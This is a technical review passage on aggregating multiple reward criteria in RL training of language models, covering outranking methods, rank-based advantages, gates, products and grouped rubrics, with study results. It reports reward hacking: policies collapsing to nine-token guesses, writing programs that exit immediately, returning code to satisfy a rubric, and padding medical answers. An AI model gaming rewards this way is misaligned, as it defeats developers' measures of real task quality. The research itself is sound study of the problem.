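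Response c beats b on both criteria, and a wins one criterion and loses the other against each of them, so the order is c, a, b. Adding three copies of the inaccurate response d moves b ahead of a, because b beats each copy on accuracy and ties on clarity, whereas a wins on accuracy but loses on clarity. The direct comparison of a and b is still a draw, but their order changes because the net flow averages each response's comparisons with the whole group.

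Reversing the order takes more responses like d under PROMETHEE than under separate normalisation, where a single d was enough. The net flow depends on how many such responses there are, not on how inaccurate they are. In a large group with equal numbers of a, b and c, more than 40% of the responses would have to be like d to reverse the order, compared with about 8% for separate normalisation.

For yes-or-no rubric items, this version of PROMETHEE ranks responses as the weighted sum does and gives GRPO the same advantages, because a lead on such an item is always one point. The same is true of graded scores if the preference function rises in a straight line and no gap between scores reaches its upper limit. That limit then acts as an exchange rate between qualities. A high score on one quality can again make up for a low score on another, and the order of two responses no longer depends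 on the other responses. PROMETHEE can therefore behave like a vote or like a weighted sum, depending on the preference function.

With the win-or-lose function, the net flow is equivalent to a weighted Borda count, a voting rule, with the criteria as voters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training is closely connected to the Borda count, with the raters as voters. So a reward model fitted to the choices of people who disagree already aggregates their preferences in a similar way.

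*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head. Suppose three of five criteria rank three responses in the order x, y, z, and the other two rank them y, z, x. Response x beats each rival by three criteria to two, but y has the higher net flow, 0.4 to 0.2. Favoring y may be an advantage in a reward, because x comes last on two criteria and y is never worse than second.

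Figueira and colleagues propose another way to get a number. Ordinary ELECTRE methods are unsuitable when every option needs a score, so their ELECTRE-Score compares options with fixed reference profiles:

1. The decision maker describes profiles for several levels, such as 20, 40, 60 and 80.
2. The outranking test compares each option with every profile.
3. The option's score is a range, from the highest level it beats to the lowest level that beats it.

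The range doesn't depend on the other options, so adding a response can't reverse the order of two others. A developer could write the profiles as combinations of reward scores and use the middle of each response's range as its reward. These rewards would be coarse, though. In the paper's example, five hotel sites share only three different ranges. If every response in a group had the same range, the group would give GRPO no learning signal.

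### Rewards built from ranks

Several training methods use related ideas, usually without the vetoes. In Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, a single reward model scores a group of $G$ responses, and training keeps only their order. The best response gets an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, with the rest evenly spaced:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

This is twice PROMETHEE's win-or-lose net flow for one criterion. Applying GOPO to each criterion and taking a weighted average of the results would therefore give PROMETHEE's ranking, as long as no scores tie.

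Choi and colleagues discard the sizes of the rewards because Bradley-Terry training teaches a reward model which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, using groups of eight responses. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned to summarise posts, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and a judge preferred the step-100 GOPO model to the final GRPO model 52% of the time.

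Some of this speed may come from larger updates. By the GOPO paper's formula, the random part of GOPO's gradient has an expected squared size 1.7 times that of GRPO's in groups of eight. GOPO also separates near-ties as widely as real differences, which ELECTRE's indifference threshold would prevent.

Fan and colleagues describe RLVR², which extends the idea to several criteria. It keeps only the order of the responses on each criterion and combines the Bradley-Terry scores for the criteria. Like GOPO, it treats a narrow lead the same as a wide one, so Fan and colleagues clip extreme scores instead of reducing them to ranks.

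### Comparing the responses in a group directly

A judge can also compare responses directly, as in *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where it compares every pair of responses in a group on every rubric item. This gives each response a win rate on each item, with a tie counting as half a win. Each item's weight combines its stated importance with how much its win rates vary and how little they overlap with those of other items. TOPSIS then computes each response's reward from its distances to the best and worst win rates in the group.

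One variant that the team tested simply takes the weighted average of the win rates. A response that wins a share $m$ of its comparisons has a net flow of $2m - 1$, so this variant is PROMETHEE with the win-or-lose function, although the weights change from group to group. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of open-ended requests after training Qwen3-8B:

| How the judge scores | How the reward combines the scores | Average |
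|---|---|---|
| Each response separately | GRPO | 54.8 |
| Each response separately | GOPO | 53.5 |
| Each response separately | GDPO | 55.6 |
| Each response separately | Distance to best and worst | 57.9 |
| In pairs, by item | Weighted average (PROMETHEE) | 59.8 |
| In pairs | Pairwise Rank | 61.5 |
| In pairs, by item | Distance to best and worst | 63.0 |

The PROMETHEE variant did better than all the methods that score responses separately, but worse than Pairwise Rank, a baseline described in *RankBuffer* (2026) that judges every pair and spaces the rewards evenly by rank. Most of the benefit seems to come from judging responses in pairs, because that change alone adds 5.2 points with the distance formula. The same model judged the responses in training and on the benchmarks, so part of the gain may be a better fit to that judge. GOPO did worse than GRPO here, in contrast to Choi and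 colleagues' results. This may be because judges often give several responses the same score, and GOPO has to put tied responses in some order.

Shen and colleagues object to weighted averages because good and bad scores cancel. Their distance formula only partly fixes this. If two criteria have equal weights and similarly spread win rates, and the best and worst rates are 1 and 0, a balanced response with win rates of 0.6 and 0.6 beats one with 0.9 and 0.3. But at lower win rates, a lopsided response with 0.7 and 0.1 beats one with 0.4 and 0.4. The formula can also reverse rankings. With equal weights, b beats a by 0.50 to 0.44 once the three copies of d are included.

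Pairwise judging also requires more judgments than separate scoring. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so four rubric items require 112 judgments instead of 32. Asking about all the items in one request per pair reduces this to 28 requests, and the average falls only to 62.2. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reduces requests further by training a ranking model that reads all the responses together and returns their order, but this lets each response affect how the model judges the others.

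Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the extra judgments with a learned preference model. It converts each response into a list of numbers once, and a formula then compares any two responses on three learned dimensions. These roughly resemble trade-offs such as helpfulness against verbosity, but nobody defined them in advance. The comparisons on a dimension can form cycles, which a Bradley-Terry score can't represent. Training uses them in three steps:

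1. On each dimension, average a response's results against the rest of the group, as a net flow does.
2. Normalise these averages within the group.
3. Add them with weights that depend on the prompt.

A monitor also checks whether one dimension dominates the variation between responses. If so, it lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained on the same preferences, reached 41.9%. With only one dimension, this method reached 44.2%, so most of the gain came from having several dimensions. Normalising all the dimensions together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points. The experiments used one starting policy and one preference dataset, so the size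 of the gain may differ with others.

The ability to represent cycles probably contributed less than the paper suggests. If three responses beat each other in a circle by equal amounts, each one's average is zero, so the cycle disappears before training uses it.

### Training without a combined reward

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) presents POLPO, a method that uses only dominance and doesn't impose an order on incomparable pairs. Suppose three programs have results of (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests. The first dominates the third, and the second is incomparable to both. Three of the six possible rankings put the first program above the third, and POLPO raises the total probability of those rankings without favouring any position for the second program. It calculates the probabilities with the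 Plackett-Luce model, scoring each response by how much more likely it is under the policy than under a reference model.

The clearest test used a small policy that fills in a program for FizzBuzz, an exercise in which the program returns "Fizz" for numbers divisible by one divisor, "Buzz" for those divisible by another, and "FizzBuzz" for those divisible by both. Each of 60 inputs was a separate check. With POLPO, the chance of a fully correct program reached 90% in all five runs for each of three pairs of divisors, after about 100,000 sampled programs. With GRPO, rewarded by the share of checks passed, it reached 90% in three of five runs for two of the pairs and one of five for the third, even with 512,000 programs. With the divisors 3 and 11, the GRPO policy passed 98% of the checks partway through training but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, the only input divisible by both.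 On the coding benchmarks MBPP and APPS, POLPO produced more fully correct programs than GRPO.

Dominance becomes rare as the number of criteria grows. If a rubric has 20 independent items and a response has a 50% chance of meeting each, one response dominates the other in only 0.6% of pairs. Dominance is more common when items tend to pass or fail together, as tests of the same program probably do.

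POLPO doesn't fully remove the influence of other responses either. In the running example, c dominates b, and a is incomparable to both. If all the responses start with equal scores, the update lowers b and doesn't change a. After adding one copy of d, which b dominates, the update raises b and still doesn't change a.

However, the training objective works with any comparison rule whose results are transitive and free of cycles, not only dominance. A developer could use ELECTRE's comparisons, which would cover many more pairs and keep the safety veto, but would first have to remove the cycles and add any comparisons that transitivity requires.

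## How can a serious failure be kept from being offset by other scores?

ELECTRE's veto compares responses in pairs, and the resulting preferences can form cycles that a developer has to deal with before using them in training. A developer who only wants to prevent high scores on other qualities from offsetting a dangerous answer's low safety score can instead keep one overall score per response and change the rule that combines the separate scores.

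Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to label an item Essential if its "omission invalidates the response", but their weighted sum let one Important and one Optional item make up for a missing Essential one. To see how other rules treat such a case, suppose response p scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for clarity and 0.1 for safety, while response q scores 0.6 on all three. The plain sum ranks p above q, 1.9 to 1.8.

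### Multiplying the scores

The weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

$$R = \prod_i s_i^{\,w_i}$$

With equal weights that add up to 1, p gets 0.43 and q gets 0.60. The weights are still rates of exchange, but between percentage changes in the scores, so halving the safety score lowers the overall score as much as halving the clarity score. Scores can't exceed 1, so a response with a safety score of 0.1 can get at most 0.46 overall. This rule fits the earlier case in which clarity is worth less in a false answer.

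Multiplying scores works only if they have a true zero. Bradley-Terry scores don't have one, and they can be negative. A response with scores of −2 and −3 would get a product of 6 and beat a response with scores of 1 and 2.

### Taking the lowest score

The minimum rule, $R = \min_i s_i$, allows no compensation. Response p gets 0.1 and q gets 0.6. The rule ignores every score except the lowest, so a response with scores of 0.5, 1 and 1 ties with one that scores 0.5 on everything, even though the first dominates the second. Adding a small fraction of the plain sum breaks such ties. The scores also need a common scale, because adding 5 to every clarity score would ensure that clarity is never the lowest.

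Noise is a further problem, since the lowest of many scores is often the lowest only because of the judge's error. If a response deserves the same score on 20 criteria and the judge's errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.9 standard deviations too low.

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, tried a softer version, which averages the scores but gives the low ones more weight:

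$$R = \frac{\sum_i e^{-s_i/T}\, s_i}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}$$

A small $T$ makes this close to the minimum, and a large $T$ makes it close to the average. However, raising a score that is already high can reduce its weight so much that the total falls. With $T = 1$, a response that scores 0 and 1 gets 0.27, while one that scores 0 and 3 gets only 0.14. The more usual soft minimum, $-T \log \sum_i e^{-s_i/T}$, doesn't have this problem.

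### The log-sigmoid transform

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* gives a version of the product that works with Bradley-Terry scores. For each criterion, the developer chooses a reference response that is good enough. The combined reward is

$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry formula, so $e^R$ is the product of the probabilities that a rater prefers the response to each reference. If raters judge each quality independently, it is also the probability that they find the response good on every criterion.

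In the paper's example, raters prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time on each of two criteria. They prefer a second response to the reference 99% of the time on one criterion and 45% on the other. The first response scores 2.2 above the reference on each criterion, and the second scores 4.6 above it on one and 0.2 below it on the other. Adding these differences gives 4.4 for both responses. Multiplying the preference rates gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the transform clearly ranks the first response higher.

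The transform can also be interpreted as filtering when training penalizes drift from the reference model. As before, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1$, this is equivalent to generating responses with the reference model and keeping each one with the probability that raters would find it good on every criterion. This interpretation doesn't hold for GRPO recipes that drop the penalty and divide by the standard deviation, although they can still use the transform.

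A high score can offset a low one only up to a limit. With two criteria, a response that matches both references has a product of 0.25. If raters would prefer a response to the reference on safety less than 25% of the time, its product stays below 0.25 even with perfect clarity. Well below the references, however, the curve is almost a straight line, so among bad responses the rule behaves much like a plain sum. Deficits of 5 and 1 give a total penalty of 6.3, compared with 6.1 for two deficits of 3.

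The team tested the transform on a small PaLM 2 model with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the untrained model's median on both. At every distance from the untrained model, the transformed sum succeeded more often than the best of nine weighted sums. It also did better when the team picked the best of up to 191 responses instead of training the model. The reward models were hard to exploit in that test and in training that stayed close to the untrained model, so the gain there probably came from rewarding balance.

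The main difficulty with the transform is choosing the references. When the team trained on harmlessness alone, they used a canned refusal as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the score at a given percentile. Without a reference, the transform did worse than raw scores. The references also replace the weights, because a criterion with a lower reference is easier to satisfy, which leaves more of the training pressure for the others.

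The independence assumption fails when two reward models measure nearly the same thing. If each gives a response a 50% chance of passing and they always agree, the true probability of passing both is 50%, but the formula gives 25%. The transform counts the shared quality twice, as a weighted sum does.

### An early comparison found no difference

In a 2024 experiment called MORLAIF, Williams trained a separate preference model for each of a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons of responses. Williams then compared seven rules for combining the models' scores, including a fitted weighted sum, the minimum, the soft minimum, the geometric mean and a low quantile determined by the worst third of the scores. Six of the rules predicted human preferences about equally well. The seventh, which penalises disagreement between the preference models, was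 left out of this test. When Williams trained GPT-2-medium with the different rules and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results, the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

This is weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter. The rules give different results only for responses that are good on some criteria and bad on others, and the test measured general preference on ordinary prompts instead of counting serious failures. GPT-2-medium may also have been too weak to find responses that exploit a summed score.

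### Requiring every item

For yes-or-no rubric items, multiplying the marks or taking the lowest gives the same all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the response meets every item and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared this reward with the share of items met, in training models to follow complicated instructions. Models trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 overall, compared with 53.6 for the share of items met and 55.7 for an average of the two. *AdvancedIF* attributes this partly to the benchmark's own scoring, which favours meeting every item, so the result is weaker evidence for tasks where partial success is useful.

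*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes both rewards as problematic for training. Under the all-or-nothing reward, if a policy meets each of 20 independent items 90% of the time, 12% of its responses meet all of them, and 35% of groups of eight contain no such response. At 80% per item, 91% of groups contain none. Every response in those groups gets 0, so they give GRPO no training signal. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that most groups carried no useful signal when the reward was 0 or 1 for the final answer. Fan and colleagues point out that even counting the items met produces many ties, because it discards the judge's confidence.

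### Priorities and constraints

Putting safety first and using the other criteria only to break ties, known as priority or lexicographic ordering, works better if safety is pass-or-fail, because ties are then common. The rule becomes a weighted sum with one very large weight:

$$R = M g + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, and $M$ is larger than the largest possible sum of the other terms. With $M = 10$ and a safety threshold of 0.5, p fails and gets only the 1.8 from its accuracy and clarity, while q passes and gets 11.2, including 10 for passing.

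GRPO's normalisation makes this rule work in stages. If half of the responses in a group pass, the standard deviation is about 5, so a difference of 0.2 in clarity changes the advantage by only 0.04. Once every response passes, $M$ cancels and differences in clarity have their full effect on the advantage. But $M$ also cancels if every response fails, and training then makes the clearest of the dangerous responses more likely.

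A constraint sets a minimum level for one reward and maximises another:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{safe}}] \ge c$$

The standard method trains on $r_{\text{help}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{safe}}$ while adjusting $\lambda$. If the required average is 0.95, the current average is 0.85 and the step size is 1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1, and it keeps rising until the policy meets the requirement. The developer therefore chooses the required average, and training determines $\lambda$. According to *Transforming and Combining Rewards*, Moskovitz and colleagues set up language-model training this way in 2023, with a threshold for each reward, but finding the thresholds required checks against true quality.

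A constraint of this kind applies to the average. A policy that gives 19 perfectly safe responses and one disastrous one has an average safety score of 0.95 and passes. Such constraints therefore suit quantities that matter in total, such as computing cost or the overall refusal rate, better than failures that harm an individual user.

### Gates in rubric training

Most of the 2026 recipes use a gate, which multiplies the reward by zero if a response fails some condition. Yu and colleagues label each rubric item essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. Their mask is

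$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential score is below 0.5} \\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential scores are from 0.5 up to 1} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward is $m$ times the weighted sum. (A second mask does the same for repetitive text and mixed languages.) If safety is the only essential item, p gets 0 and q keeps its full weighted sum. One essential item may be partly satisfied, but two may not.

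Yu and colleagues apply the mask after stretching the scores within the group, so whether a response passes can depend on the other responses. Suppose the threshold for stretching is 0.5 and the essential scores in a group are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Stretching turns the 0.6 into 0.4, and that response gets no reward. Without the response that scored 0.4, the 0.6 would become 0.5 and pass. Applying the mask to the original scores would avoid this.

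The whole recipe averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image question-answering benchmarks, depending on the training data, while rewarding only the final answer averaged 76.4 to 77.4. This comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect, because the recipe also adds rubrics and changes how the judge works.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did test a gate separately. At each training step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the response is exploiting the rubric, the judge repairs the exploited item or adds a new one that every response must satisfy to get any reward. For example, one user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric only checked that the output was "a script". The policy returned Python code, so the judge added an item requiring a broadcast script.

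| Reward in *CARE* | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric only | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| New items averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| New items as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Vetoes written without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 |

Vetoes did better than averaging the same kind of item into the score on these two tests and on a third. The last row suggests that how well a veto works depends on the judge's reliability. People agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when it had the reference answer, but with only 67% when it didn't. Training on vetoes from the less reliable judge led to a much lower score than the original rubric on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, although it still helped on Arena-Hard.

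A strict gate, which withholds the reward if any essential item fails, can be unreliable even when the judge is usually right about each item. Yu and colleagues' judge scores 95% of criteria correctly. If its errors are independent and equally common in both directions, a response that satisfies every essential item would still lose its reward 14% of the time with three such items and 64% of the time with 20. Under a weighted sum, it would lose only about 5% of its points on average in either case.

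Multiplying by zero also works only if zero is the lowest possible reward. If a rubric has negative weights, or the other rewards are Bradley-Terry scores, an acceptable response can score −0.2 and rank below a dangerous one that the gate has set to 0. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids negative totals by adding up only the items with positive weights. It uses pitfall items to veto both that credit and the credit for the final answer.

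### Withholding credit that rests on a failed condition

Some items deserve credit only if another item holds. Citing evidence well is worth little when the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric. Their method, GEAR, then discounts each item's score $p_i$ according to the items it depends on:

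$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $\hat q_j$ is the discounted score of the item that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of its credit that $i$ keeps if that item fails. The share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the item applies at all. Suppose citing evidence scores 0.9 and has factual accuracy as a strong prerequisite. If accuracy scores 0.9, the credit for citing evidence is 0.83; if accuracy scores 0.1, it is 0.25. GEAR then takes the usual weighted sum of the discounted scores.

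The team trained two policies with the same rubrics and judges and changed only the aggregation. These are the averages over benchmarks of medicine, writing and law, with three runs each:

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum, which Lv and colleagues attribute to noisy judgments. The gates were extremely strict, though. When people agreed that a condition held, the gates kept only 23% of the credit that depended on it, compared with 65% for GEAR. This is good evidence against gates that discard most deserved credit, but a more lenient gate might have done better.

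The dependencies themselves matter, since a graph with randomly rewired connections scored slightly below the plain sum on the medical benchmark. A simpler way to use them, writing each condition into the text of the dependent item and keeping the weighted sum, raised the average over both policies from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to GEAR's 73.3. Under GEAR, items that the graph doesn't connect can still offset each other, so a polite tone could make up for a factual error.

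### The same criteria with different aggregation

The most informative experiment is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained small Qwen3 models on medical rubrics of 20 to 30 items and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

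Training on the usual weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The responses became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

Before training, the team looked for the cause by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the most important advice and mentioning something easy.

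Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the steps of a medical consultation, such as recognising an emergency or planning tests. A group earns its weight only if all its items hold:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with item $i$, $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights. Suppose a group has four items. If the policy meets each of the other three 90% of the time, going from never meeting the fourth to always meeting it adds 73% of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the policy meets each of the others only 30% of the time, the same change adds 3%. Meeting easy items in groups that the policy otherwise fails therefore adds little to the expected reward. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description that ends with a condition for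 failing it, such as delaying urgent care.

These are the averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
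| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and slightly raised coverage. Better weights and shorter answers recovered almost none of it. This is strong evidence that adding up separate items caused part of the loss.

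It is weaker evidence for strict gates, because partial credit within groups worked as well as all-or-nothing. So did having the judge read the whole list and give one grade, which was also the best variant for Gunjal and colleagues. In all of these rewards, no item earns points by itself. The version with a single group of items shows the drawback of strictness, because about two thirds of its groups of responses got identical rewards and so gave the policy no training signal.

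A missing criterion also explains part of the damage. When the team added one heavily weighted item requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, the weighted sum's appropriateness score rose to 34.2, nearly matching grouping. Adding the same item to ProRubric gave 43.1. Every version still scored below the untrained model, partly because the groups' scores are added together, so extra material can still raise the total. Ordinary supervised training on good example answers reached 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered scores on MedQA and GPQA-Diamond, two tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

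The results also differ by subject. On a separate set of general criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. In dialogue, grouping the original items helped about as much as ProRubric did. In science it helped only a little, and rewriting the groups mattered more. All these scores come from a judge model, which agreed with physicians' labels about as well as physicians agree with each other.

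### Matching the rule to the criterion

A gate, which multiplies the total score by zero when a response fails, suits failures that make the rest of the response worthless, such as answering in the wrong language. The judge must detect the failure reliably, and the policy must usually avoid it. If only 5% of responses pass, two thirds of groups of eight contain no passing response. Every response in those groups scores zero, which gives the policy no training signal, so the developer should first train on a graded score and add the gate later. A large penalty preserves the score differences between failing responses, but training then favours the most polished failures. If the failures are dangerous, that is probably worse than having no signal.

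Items that are only useful together belong in a group. A triage rubric might have separate items for recognising a stroke, recommending an ambulance and saying so at the start, and a response that misses any one of them may have failed the patient. If one item only makes another relevant, the simplest fix is to write that condition into the second item. GEAR's discounts are worth considering when there are many such links.

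The log-sigmoid transform suits qualities that come in degrees, such as helpfulness, if the developer can specify what level is good enough. The weighted product is an alternative when the scores have a true zero. The minimum is best reserved for a few reliable scores on the same scale, such as the accuracy of each section of a report. Compensation is usually harmless for tone, formatting and other preferences, and a weighted sum gives the policy a signal from each of them.

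Developers can test a proposed gate on responses from the model before training. The share that passes shows how many groups of responses would provide a training signal, and reading a sample of the rejected responses shows how often the judge's rejections are wrong.

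## What does training do to a combined reward?

Testing a combined reward on the policy's current responses can miss what training will produce. The reward can rank almost all of those responses correctly but wrongly give a high score to a kind of response the policy rarely writes. Training can then make that kind of response the usual one.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a team from the University of British Columbia and Amazon trained Qwen3-1.7B on hard mathematics problems, rewarding correctness and brevity equally. Before training, 2.4% of the model's answers were shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words). After 500 training steps, practically every answer was that short, and the average length was nine tokens, just enough for a guess in the required format. The team calls it multi-reward hacking when the combined reward rises while performance on the main task gets worse, even if each reward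 is sensible by itself.

### Why guessing wins

The team explains this with a very simple policy. For a given prompt it can make a short guess, make a serious attempt, or do something useless that earns nothing. With probability $\eta$, a guess earns both rewards, and so does an attempt. Otherwise the guess earns only the brevity reward, while the attempt earns only the correctness reward with probability $\rho$ and nothing if it fails. Under a plain sum, the guess leads on average by

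$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.6, a guess earns 1.1 on average and an attempt earns 0.74. Unlike a guess, an attempt sometimes earns nothing.

The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives a higher score for one reward than for none, and never gives a lower score for both than for one. Under any such rule, GRPO's average update drives the probability of guessing towards 1 wherever the policy starts, unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ is exactly 1.

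Guesses can take over late in training. In one calculation, attempts succeed 91% of the time, and the policy starts with 45% attempts and 5% guesses. Attempts become more common at first, but guesses later displace them. If correctness should get 90% of the weight, a policy that always attempts has a value of 0.83, and the final policy has a value of 0.19.

The theorem doesn't show that guessing is wrong, however. Equal weights imply that a short false answer is worth as much as a long correct one, and if that were true, guessing would be the right behavior. Part of the problem is that brevity has too much weight relative to correctness, which a developer can try to fix by lowering it.

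### A weight that is safe only on easy prompts

Suppose that no response earns both rewards, and that correctness has weight $w_c$ and brevity $w_b$. A guess always earns $w_b$, and an attempt earns $\rho\,w_c$ on average. Attempts pay better only if

$$w_b < \rho\,w_c.$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an attempt that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.54 on average, compared with 0.1 for the guess. On a hard prompt where attempts succeed 5% of the time, an attempt earns only 0.045, less than the guess. The same weights apply to every prompt in the training set, so the weight that rewards the guess has to be low enough for the hardest prompt.

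GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the limit. The table gives the largest brevity weight, as a fraction of the correctness weight, at which the simple policy still learns to attempt the problem:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | By average reward | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
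| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

GRPO allows a larger brevity weight than the average does on easy prompts, and a smaller one on hard prompts. For the last entry, the team tried brevity weights down to a thousandth of the correctness weight, and the policy still learned to guess. Suppose a group of eight responses has one guess and seven failed attempts. Only the guess earns a reward, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the guess has an advantage of 2.65 whether the brevity weight is 0.1 or 0.001. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, all seven fail 8% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, all seven fail 48% of the time. Leaving out the division restores the limits in the second column.

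The proof covers only yes-or-no rewards, with each prompt treated separately and $\rho$ fixed, whereas a real policy gets better at problems with practice and carries habits from one prompt to another. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly guessing takes over. In one calculation, with $\rho$ at 0.5 and $\eta$ at 0.8, it took a million updates. Nor does the theorem cover separate normalisation, as in MO-GRPO, which can give a guess and a successful attempt different advantages even when their total rewards are equal. In the team's calculations, that method sometimes kept the policy attempting problems, depending on $\eta$ and on where the policy started.

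### What happened to real models

The team trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, always with correctness as the primary reward. The secondary reward was either for brevity or for a negative final answer. The second is a deliberate flaw, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four responses is correct:

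| Reward | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Qwen3-4B, negative answers | Llama-3.1-8B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.873 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.926 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | not reported |
| Normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.075 |
| Constrained | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.235 |
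| Secondary reward only if correct | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.936 |

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected Qwen3-4B from the flawed reward but not from the brevity reward. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which solves fewer problems, the same weights did not protect against the flawed reward either. Lower weights delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The constrained version is a weaker test than its name suggests, because it required at least half of the responses to earn the *secondary* reward, whereas most developers would set a minimum for correctness. Its failure is still informative. Once the policy exceeded the minimum, the weight of the secondary reward fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. But the policy kept giving nine-token answers, probably because it no longer wrote serious attempts that training could have reinforced.

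Taking the lower of the two rewards also fails, because a correct long answer then gets no reward and a lucky guess is the easiest way to get any. The log-sigmoid transform didn't help either, because when both rewards are yes-or-no and have the same reference, it gives GRPO the same advantages as the plain sum. A small penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference, and a large one stopped the model from learning the task.

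The results were similar for programming. The team rewarded programs for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Training on the plain sum of the rewards taught Qwen3-1.7B to write programs that exit immediately, and its pass@4 fell from 0.176 to zero.

The brevity results probably exaggerate the danger for larger models. The team limited Qwen3-4B's answers to 512 tokens, and the untrained model averaged 497, so many of its attempts must have run out of room, which made serious attempts unusually risky. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a limit of 4,096 tokens. With the plain sum, it also collapsed to nine-token answers early on, but it recovered and ended with an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. The flawed reward's harm was harder to notice with this model, because accuracy matched the correctness-only run for most of training before falling to 0.044.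 A developer who had stopped earlier would have thought the sum was safe.

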